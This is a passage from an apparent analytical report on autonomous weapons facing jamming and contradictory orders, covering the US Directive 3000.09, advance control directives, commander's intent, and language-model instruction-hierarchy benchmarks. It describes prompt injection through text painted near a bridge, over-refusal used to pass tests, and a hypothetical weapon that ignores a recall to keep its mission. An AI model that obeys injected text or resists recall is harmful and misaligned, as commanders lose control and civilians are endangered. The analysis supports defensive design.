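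A slow recovery can also let an enemy disable the weapon with less jamming. Suppose the enemy jams the link for one second in every 30. If permission to attack returns as soon as the link does, the weapon may attack about 97 per cent of the time. If the weapon first needs 30 seconds of unbroken contact, it never regains permission, because the link stays up for only 29 seconds at a time. The jammer transmits for about 3 per cent of the time, which makes it hard to locate. Oktenli recognises that intermittent jamming takes less effort and is harder to find than continuous jamming, but he worries that it may restore permission too early, not that it may keep permission from returning.

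A looser rule, such as 54 good seconds out of the last 60, would defeat these pulses. But the weapon would still lose permission at each pulse and regain it a second later, so the flapping would return. An officer could renew permission between pulses, but would have to do so every 30 seconds for each weapon.

Independent sensors can help a drone check a target without its link. If a camera and a radar each mistake one decoy in 100 for a tank, and their errors are unrelated, both will be fooled by one decoy in 10,000. But a decoy with a tank's shape and a metal skin may fool both, and then the second sensor adds almost nothing.

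If an army lets a drone attack some targets while it is jammed, nobody can call off those attacks, however good the drone's sensors are. This may be acceptable for a radar on a warship far out at sea, but it is much harder to accept for a truck on a road that civilians also use. As the army exempts more targets from the ban on attacking under jamming, the sanctuary that jamming creates shrinks, and more attacks depend on instructions a commander gave before losing contact.

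## The US weapons directive and orders written before launch

A weapon that has lost contact can act only on the instructions it already holds, which may no longer fit the situation. The US Department of Defense addresses part of this problem in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its attack within limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

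The limits cover time, area and other relevant conditions. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack missile launchers inside a ten-kilometre square between 6:00 and 6:30. At 6:28, the launcher it is tracking drives out of the square. The munition has to break off or get further input from an operator, even though the launcher is the kind of target the commander wanted to destroy.

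Scharre (2023) points out that the 2012 version of the rule limited only the duration of an attack, and that the limit on area is new. He also notes that the standard has become softer. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons followed the rule, but now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

The Department of Defense's 2023 text also requires weapons to "obtain" an operator's input before continuing, whereas the 2012 text required them only to "seek" it. Read literally, the 2012 wording allowed a weapon to request input and continue without a reply. The 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) observed, but it defines an operator as a person, so the input cannot come from another machine.

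### When the link fails

The directive has no separate clause on lost communications. What a weapon may do without a link depends on its type and on whether it is still within its limits:

- A semi-autonomous weapon may finish attacking a target that an operator has selected, but may not choose a new one.
- An autonomous weapon that is still within its limits may go on choosing and attacking targets.
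- A weapon that has reached its limits cannot obtain an answer, so it must end the attack.

If the munition in the example loses its link at 6:05, it can therefore hunt for another 25 minutes while nobody can call it off. The directive lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Reviewers could use this duty to insist that a particular weapon stop attacking when its link fails, but the directive does not require this of every weapon.

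The directive's wording may have changed since. In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

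The Pentagon also wants many more of these weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September that orders a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that another memo two months later set near-term deadlines for that work.

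### What the rule leaves open

The directive does not specify which of two operators prevails when they disagree. Suppose one operator launched the munition and another, closer to the target, shares control of it. At 6:30 it requests input from both on whether to continue. The first orders it to continue and the second orders it to stop, so the munition has obtained operator input that does not determine what it should do. The directive refers to "commander and operator intentions" in a single phrase and does not rank them for cases where they differ, so an army has to add its own ranking.

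The directive also does not limit how long a weapon may wait for an operator's answer. The weapon may not continue the attack while it waits. A parked ground robot can easily comply by holding fire for an hour, but a munition with eight minutes of fuel left has to do something else when the fuel runs out, and the directive does not specify what.

Ending an attack can also endanger people. Suppose an uncrewed machine gun is ordered to cover six soldiers crossing a field, with a time limit of 6:30. At 6:30 the soldiers are still in the open and the link is dead. If the gun follows the directive, it stops firing and leaves them exposed. The commander could have set the limit at 6:45, but if the soldiers had crossed on time, the gun could have kept firing for 15 minutes after they were safe. The directive also allows limits other than time and area, so she could have tied the limit to an event,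 such as the last soldier reaching the far wall, but the gun would then have to recognise that event correctly.

The rule applies only to attacks, so it would not settle the conflict at the bridge. Unarmed vehicles fall outside the directive altogether.

### Testing the moves between states

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the first review, the officials must verify that the weapon is designed to end an engagement or seek operator input if it cannot stay within the limits its commander and operator intended. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch urged the Defense Department to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

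The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. It treats the weapon's software as having operating states, which might include searching, tracking and waiting for an answer. A "state transition matrix" describes how the software can move from one state to another. After the first operational tests, the Pentagon's testing director can require extra tests for each new or revised state. A change to the matrix may require testing the whole weapon again.

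This approach suits contradictory orders because a machine may work well in every state and still get stuck between two of them. A weapon with six states has 30 possible moves between them, and adding a seventh state for resolving contradictory orders raises the total to 42. Testing each of the 12 new moves with a working, dead and intermittent link takes 36 tests. The directive does not specifically require a test with contradictory orders. In 2024 the department issued a separate manual, 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

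### Orders written in advance

An army can avoid some questions during a mission by answering them before launch. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes doing this in a document called an advance control directive. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, took the idea from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

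The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, decision scientists, and experts in simulation, technology and operations. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The commander in charge would then sign the directive and accept responsibility for what the machine does under it. More senior commanders would need to understand the directive's main decision points, and Devitt suggests that they should usually bear ultimate responsibility.

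The directive would set out the missions the machine may carry out, their limits, the commander's goals and the risks she accepts. It would also cover legal duties, the recovery of a damaged machine and the records the machine must keep. It would apply for a set period when the machine is out of contact and nobody can intervene. During that time, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and follow the instructions for the one that matches. Once contact returned, it would send the commander a record of what it had done.

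Devitt's less controversial examples include torpedoes sent to disable a ship and robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. She argues that if the use of a weapon is justified, such a directive should set out the justification, but she does not endorse any particular weapon.

A directive for the robot at the bridge could state that an order from another unit counts only if the captain confirms it. It could also require the robot to wait for an answer until 6:44 and then withdraw without firing. The captain would have made these choices before either order existed, with a lawyer's advice and time to think.

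### Unforeseen conflicts and outdated directives

Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Advance care directives have been of some use, for example to patients with dementia, but a large body of evidence fails to link them to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even careful conversations rarely cover what later happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to functions that people are able to plan for, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. But the commander may change her mind after the link fails, and the machine will then carry out a plan she no longer wants.

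The number of situations to plan for also grows quickly as circumstances are added. If ten circumstances can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations. A team that spent ten minutes on each would need about 170 hours. With 20 circumstances, it would need about 20 years of working day and night. In practice, the team would group similar cases and overlook some that matter. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard, and helping them might reveal its position. If the team had not planned for this situation, the vessel might sail past.

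The machine also has to recognise when no scenario fits. Software that always picks the closest match will apply an instruction to every situation, even when none was written for it. Faulty sensor data can also produce a false match. Devitt describes a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when the object is a cardboard cut-out made to fool it. A directive therefore needs a default for unfamiliar situations. For an attack, the US end-or-ask rule could be that default if commanders treated unfamiliar situations as outside the weapon's limits.

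A directive can become outdated even if the team foresaw everything correctly. Suppose a commander permits attacks on any vehicle on a road that civilians have left, and two days later the civilians return. An expiry time would help, but if the directive expires after six hours and the link is down for eight, the machine has no authority for the last two. If the directive lasts three days, the machine may attack the returning families. The commander could add a condition that the machine can check itself, such as stopping if it detects a bus, but this works only for signs of change that she anticipated.

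### The wounded soldier and the fallen tree

Military officers have long prepared for unforeseen situations by explaining the purpose of their orders. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), which shares its main title with Devitt's paper, applies this practice to robots. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The commander decides what subordinates should achieve and why, and lets them work out how. This style of leadership, called mission command, dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command.

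Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A soldier needs surgery immediately, but enemy air defences make a helicopter too risky. The commander gives the task to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. She rejects the fastest because it is exposed and the best hidden because it is slow and steep, and chooses a partly covered route between them. (The paper does not specify the commander's sex.)

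She tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report back immediately if its exposure to detection rises above the normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, it should "notify me with a recommendation". The journey then tests these instructions:

| What happens | Effect on travel time | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Dry ground throws up dust, which makes it easier to detect | Slowing down adds 2 to 3 per cent | Slows down and reports the change |
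| A fallen tree blocks the track | A detour adds 7 per cent | Sends the commander a message about the detour |
| The message fails to get through | Waiting would add more | Takes the detour without an answer |
| The message arrives partway through the detour | No further change | Continues after the commander approves |

The soldier reaches the hospital. Hepworth and colleagues consider the detour a success for mission command because the vehicle exceeded a limit to achieve the commander's purpose.

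The story also shows how much can depend on the wording of an order. The commander told the vehicle to notify her, and it tried to. She did not say whether it had to wait for her approval, although the paper describes the detour as originally unapproved. Her order also left unclear whether the 5 per cent limit applied to each change or to the total. Two detours that each added 4 per cent would be allowed under the first reading but not the second. On a one-hour journey, the limit allows three extra minutes, but the detour adds just over four, and the detour and slower driving together add about six.

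The vehicle's decision looks right partly because the detour was safe. Suppose the commander had set the 5 per cent limit because she knew longer detours in that area would lead through a minefield. With the same information as before, the vehicle would have made the same choice and perhaps killed the soldier. A human driver might have made the same mistake, but a commander could reduce the risk by marking each limit as flexible or absolute. The vehicle could then exceed a flexible limit if it could not reach her, but would have to stop at an absolute one.

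### Can a machine apply commander's intent?

In 2020 the researcher Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could follow commander's intent, because the uncertainty of battle makes the context unclear. Hepworth and colleagues changed this answer to "yes", based on their story and recent advances in AI. The story is weak evidence, since they invented both the vehicle and its good judgement. They also acknowledge that a real version would need the intent in a form a machine can process.

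They propose formal languages and structured descriptions of roles, goals and constraints for this purpose. A commander could use these to give the vehicle orders that rank saving the soldier above arriving on time. The orders would not necessarily specify how much extra danger the soldier should face to keep the rest of the unit hidden, and the commander might not know this herself until she had to choose.

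There is also no accepted way to check whether a machine has understood. Hepworth and colleagues note that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, by testing how well people understand the machine. The vehicle in the story repeats its mission and main constraints back to the commander before it leaves. This would catch a missing instruction, but a machine can repeat an order correctly and still apply it badly. A better check would be to ask the vehicle what it would do if a tree blocked the track and the radio failed, and correct any mistakes in its answer before it leaves.

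Giving an armed robot the same freedom would be riskier. Suppose a weapon is allowed to attack tanks inside an area, and the tanks drive out of it while the link is down. The commander wanted to stop the tanks, so a weapon with the evacuation vehicle's freedom might follow them and attack. The US directive forbids this because the weapon would continue an attack beyond its limits without an operator's input. An army could still use commander's intent to guide how the weapon moves, watches and reports, while treating the limits on its attacks as absolute.

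### The case for control during the attack

Supporters of "meaningful human control" want a person to be able to intervene while a weapon is operating. According to Devitt, the ICRC calls for this, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For example, in the case of the returning families, a supervisor can notice them, understand that the directive is out of date and stop the attack, even if nobody planned for their return.

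Hepworth and colleagues reply that constant supervision needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam or exploit. Such supervision also slows the weapon to human speed and removes much of the benefit of autonomy. They argue that armies already assign responsibility through command, without requiring an officer to control everything a subordinate does. In their view, a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment, so someone is always responsible. Devitt adds that people cannot reason carefully at the speed of a fast battle, but they can do so beforehand.

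These arguments show that control during an attack will often be impossible or slow, but not that the attack should go ahead without it. The comparison with human subordinates is also incomplete. An officer can delegate to a sergeant partly because the sergeant may recognise and refuse an unlawful order, and can answer for the decision afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines and instead propose confidence based on training, testing and certification. They place accountability partly with the military unit, whereas Devitt considers it critical to tie each action to particular people. Her approach makes it easier to establish who approved an attack on the families, but the person who signed the directive may have had no way of knowing that the families would return.

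Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations' group of government experts on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A supporter of advance directives could argue that careful planning satisfies both the newer UN phrase and the US one, while a critic could reply that only live supervision is appropriate in a town full of civilians.

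Delegation is easier to justify for the evacuation vehicle than for most weapons, because stopping at the tree could have killed the soldier. A munition that has lost contact can usually abandon its attack, and the commander can send another later. Defences against incoming missiles are the main exception, since holding fire for a few seconds may kill the people they protect. The US directive exempts many of these defences from senior review if they fire only at objects such as missiles and an operator supervises them, but it does not exempt them from the end-or-ask rule.

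## Language models given conflicting instructions

Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to express their intent in formal languages that a machine can process. Several companies are trying to let soldiers use ordinary words instead. The companies use large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to respond to written or spoken requests.

Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a test in California in which one command phrase led to a drone strike. A large model made by the start-up Scout AI planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models on an off-road vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to its position and launched the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. Nobody intervened during the strike. Scout AI estimates that the system needs at least another year of development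 before deployment.

One project at an earlier stage is a $100 million competition that the Pentagon opened in January 2026 for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for groups of drones. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, several defence officials want language models to translate commands but not to control how the drones behave. OpenAI is taking part through a partner and limits its contribution to functions such as voice control. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* cautions that military swarms are not yet reliable.

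In October 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems and Primordial Labs agreed to explore natural-language control of combat vehicles (Singsit, 2026, *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control*). The head of another company, Rivet, envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). These systems are being demonstrated or planned and are not in service.

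### Ranks that a model learns

A language model can receive instructions from several sources. The company that builds a product on the model writes standing instructions, usually in a "system message". The user makes requests, and the model may also read text from tools such as a web search or an email account. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI proposed ranking these sources in an "instruction hierarchy" and training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when they conflict. OpenAI's published rules have five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline.

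Developers teach a model which instructions take priority by giving it many conflicts and rewarding it for following the right instruction. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini this way and raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. They warn that a model can learn to refuse too much, since refusing is an easy way to avoid following the wrong instruction. A robot that refused too much would fail to carry out valid orders.

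JAUS software compares two authority codes, and 120 beats 100 however the officers phrase their orders. In a language model, rank is only one influence on the reply, and tone is another. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that on text-generation tasks, the average score for following the higher-ranked instruction fell from 28.3 to 10.4 when the lower-ranked one was worded more strictly. Asimov's robot on Mercury had a similar weakness, because it gave less weight to a casually worded order.

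*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models given conflicting instructions and found that some tended to follow the system message, others tended to follow the user, and in others the rank made no difference.

### How models failed in 2025

IHEval, a standard set of test tasks for language models, includes one in which the system message was an instruction to extract the verbs from the user's message, while the user asked for a translation into Spanish. Across nine tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91.9 out of 100 when its inputs had no order of priority and 70.0 when inputs of different priority conflicted. Qwen-2 72B fell from 87.6 to 47.8, and LLaMA-3.1-70B from 92.3 to 14.0. Adding a message that explained the order of priority raised LLaMA's score only to 17.1.

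The researchers also sorted the errors, partly by hand and partly with another language model:

| What the model did wrong | Formatting rules | Language tasks | Password protection | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed only the lower-ranked instruction | 87% | 61% | 93% | 66% |
| Carried out both | – | 9% | – | 9% |
| Mixed the two | 10% | 10% | – | 2% |
| Did the right task badly because of the conflicting text | – | 18% | 7% | 21% |
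| Did neither, for example by refusing | 3% | 1% | – | 1% |

Choosing the wrong instruction was by far the most common error, but mixing two orders could be worse for a robot. One model mixed its instructions by extracting the verbs and giving them in Spanish. A robot at the bridge that mixed its orders might withdraw one kilometre instead of two and hold that position until noon, which would suit neither the captain nor the major.

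Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models 1,200 prompts with simple contradictions. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user fewer than five. Given one instruction alone, the models followed it in 75 to 91 per cent of cases. When two conflicted, the average rate at which a model obeyed only the higher-ranked one ranged from 9.6 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8 per cent (GPT-4o mini).

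The models rarely asked for clarification. When the two instructions were in separate messages, the models acknowledged the conflict in only 0.1 to 20.3 per cent of replies, including those that only explained which instruction the model had followed. IHEval discourages requests for clarification because they treat both instructions as equal in rank. That makes sense for a shop's chatbot, but the captain and the major may be equal, in which case asking is right.

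### Better scores with two ranks than with twelve

Newer models do much better when instructions from two ranks conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model versions on 2,323 conflicts. In some tests the user contradicted the system message, and in others a tool returned text containing an instruction the user had not given.

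| Model | Followed the system message over the user | Followed the user over tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The second column matters for a robot that reads text through its cameras or radio. An enemy could paint "withdraw two kilometres" on a board beside the bridge, and the model should treat the message as something it has seen, not as an order.

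Language models followed a ban on using any tools in only 53.2 per cent of tests on average, compared with 89.5 per cent for a ban on one particular tool. Because a model acts through its tools, a ban on all of them resembles an order to hold fire. A model can pass a test by refusing to answer if the higher-ranked instruction is a prohibition, so a high score does not guarantee that the model did anything useful.

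OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest flagship model scored 99.99 per cent on its own tests, in which users try to override higher-ranked instructions. That is one failure in 10,000 attempts. If every attempt independently had the same chance of working, an enemy would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 7,000 attempts.

Astra is also more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. OpenAI warns developers that it can therefore stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. A robot using such a model would hand back control more often.

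An army needs more than two ranks of instruction, because an ordinary chat system would count a captain and a major both as users and not distinguish between them. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested models on instructions with up to 12 ranks in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). They gave each instruction a numbered rank and told the model to follow the one with the lower number, or the later one in a tie. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5 per cent, according to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026). GPT-5.4 averaged 97.8 per cent on IH-Benchmark.

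Strict marking explains some of this gap. A coding task has six winning instructions on average, and the model passes only if it follows all of them and writes code that works. A model that followed each of six instructions 87 per cent of the time, independently, would follow all six in only about 43 per cent of tasks. Strict marking is still relevant to military robots, because an officer who gives a robot six orders needs all six carried out.

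The models also reacted to details that should make no difference. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 dropped by more than 8 per cent when the researchers changed only how they wrote the ranks. Changing the numbers could also affect the result, even if their order stayed the same.

### A recall that contradicts the mission

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe a hypothetical weapon whose objective is to "defend at all costs". When the situation calms down, commanders try to recall the weapon. It treats the recall as contradicting its objective and keeps operating, which could escalate the conflict again.

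They present this scenario as an example of the "stop button problem", in which a system resists being shut down because that would interfere with its mission. It shows why commanders should worry about such a system, but it is not a test result and does not indicate how likely the failure is.

A weapon with no tendency to resist control could still ignore a recall if its designers ranked the instructions badly. If the army puts "defend at all costs" in the system message and the recall arrives as a user message, a model that follows its hierarchy perfectly will keep defending, because the system message ranks higher. Training the model to follow the hierarchy more reliably would then make this failure more likely. A model that is swayed by tone could also keep defending because "at all costs" is worded so strictly.

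The army could avoid this by stating in the system message that a valid recall cancels the mission. The model would still have to interpret the recall correctly, and in ordinary speech "stop" can mean stop firing, stop moving or abandon the mission. A dedicated stop command would have one fixed meaning.

### Why a text score does not describe a weapon

Most of these tests concern the format, wording or content of a reply. Geng and colleagues tested only single exchanges, whereas a mission may involve hours of messages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* leaves open whether its findings about the model's internal workings apply to safety-critical conflicts. IH-Benchmark is closer to a robot's work because some of its models operate simulated tools over several steps, but they act as coding, shopping and health-support assistants.

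The benchmarks also leave out much of what makes contradictory orders hard in battle. They specify the rank of each instruction, while a robot may not know whether an order is genuine. A correct answer scores the same whether it takes one second or thirty. Errors aren't weighted by harm. A model that fails 2 per cent of tests might have used a forbidden word or closed the wrong customer's support ticket, but the same failure rate on a weapon could include firing after an order to stop.

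A published score may not apply to the model inside the weapon. Scout AI retrains general models for planning and perception, which could strengthen or weaken what they learned about whose instructions take priority. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, supports military use of AI but says it is hard to verify that such models are reliable and secure. An army would have to test the complete weapon with contradictory orders, delayed messages and a failing radio.

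### What to keep outside the model

Engineers can limit the effects of a model's mistakes by leaving some tasks to ordinary software. At the bridge, this software would check the code, number and expiry time of the major's message before the model received it. The model would then translate the message into a standard form, such as "withdraw, 2 km, now". The software would compare this with the stored order, "hold, bridge, until 12:00", detect the conflict, and either apply the army's ranking or send both orders to an officer.

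An independent timer would start the fallback at the deadline, even if the model had not finished its reply. The stop command would have its own route to the weapon and remove the weapon's permission to fire, so it would work even if the model had misread every other order.

CNews's *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА* (2026) describes a Russian system that already uses a similar sequence. It accepts spoken or typed orders for groups of ground and air robots, checks whether the robots can carry out the task, divides the work among them and waits for the operator to confirm the plan manually. This lets the operator catch orders the software has misinterpreted, but it takes time and depends on the operator reading the plan carefully.

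Authentication keeps forged radio messages away from the model, but the camera may still show it the words painted on the sign beside the bridge. To guard against this, engineers could use one model to translate authenticated orders and another to describe the camera pictures, and let only the first create orders.

Ordinary software can't detect every conflict between orders. It can compare places and times, but it may not recognise that "stop every vehicle" conflicts with "don't let anyone know you're there". A language model may be better at this. It could flag the conflict and pass both orders to an officer in their original words, without choosing between them. But if it misses the conflict, the software will treat the orders as compatible.

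Restricting a model to translation and warnings also gives up much of its appeal. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, argues that older military systems can only follow fixed scripts, while his can adapt. An army could keep some of that flexibility by letting the model plan routes and divide up tasks and having ordinary software control the permission state. A bad plan might still send the robot to the wrong end of the bridge, but the model could not give itself permission to fire.
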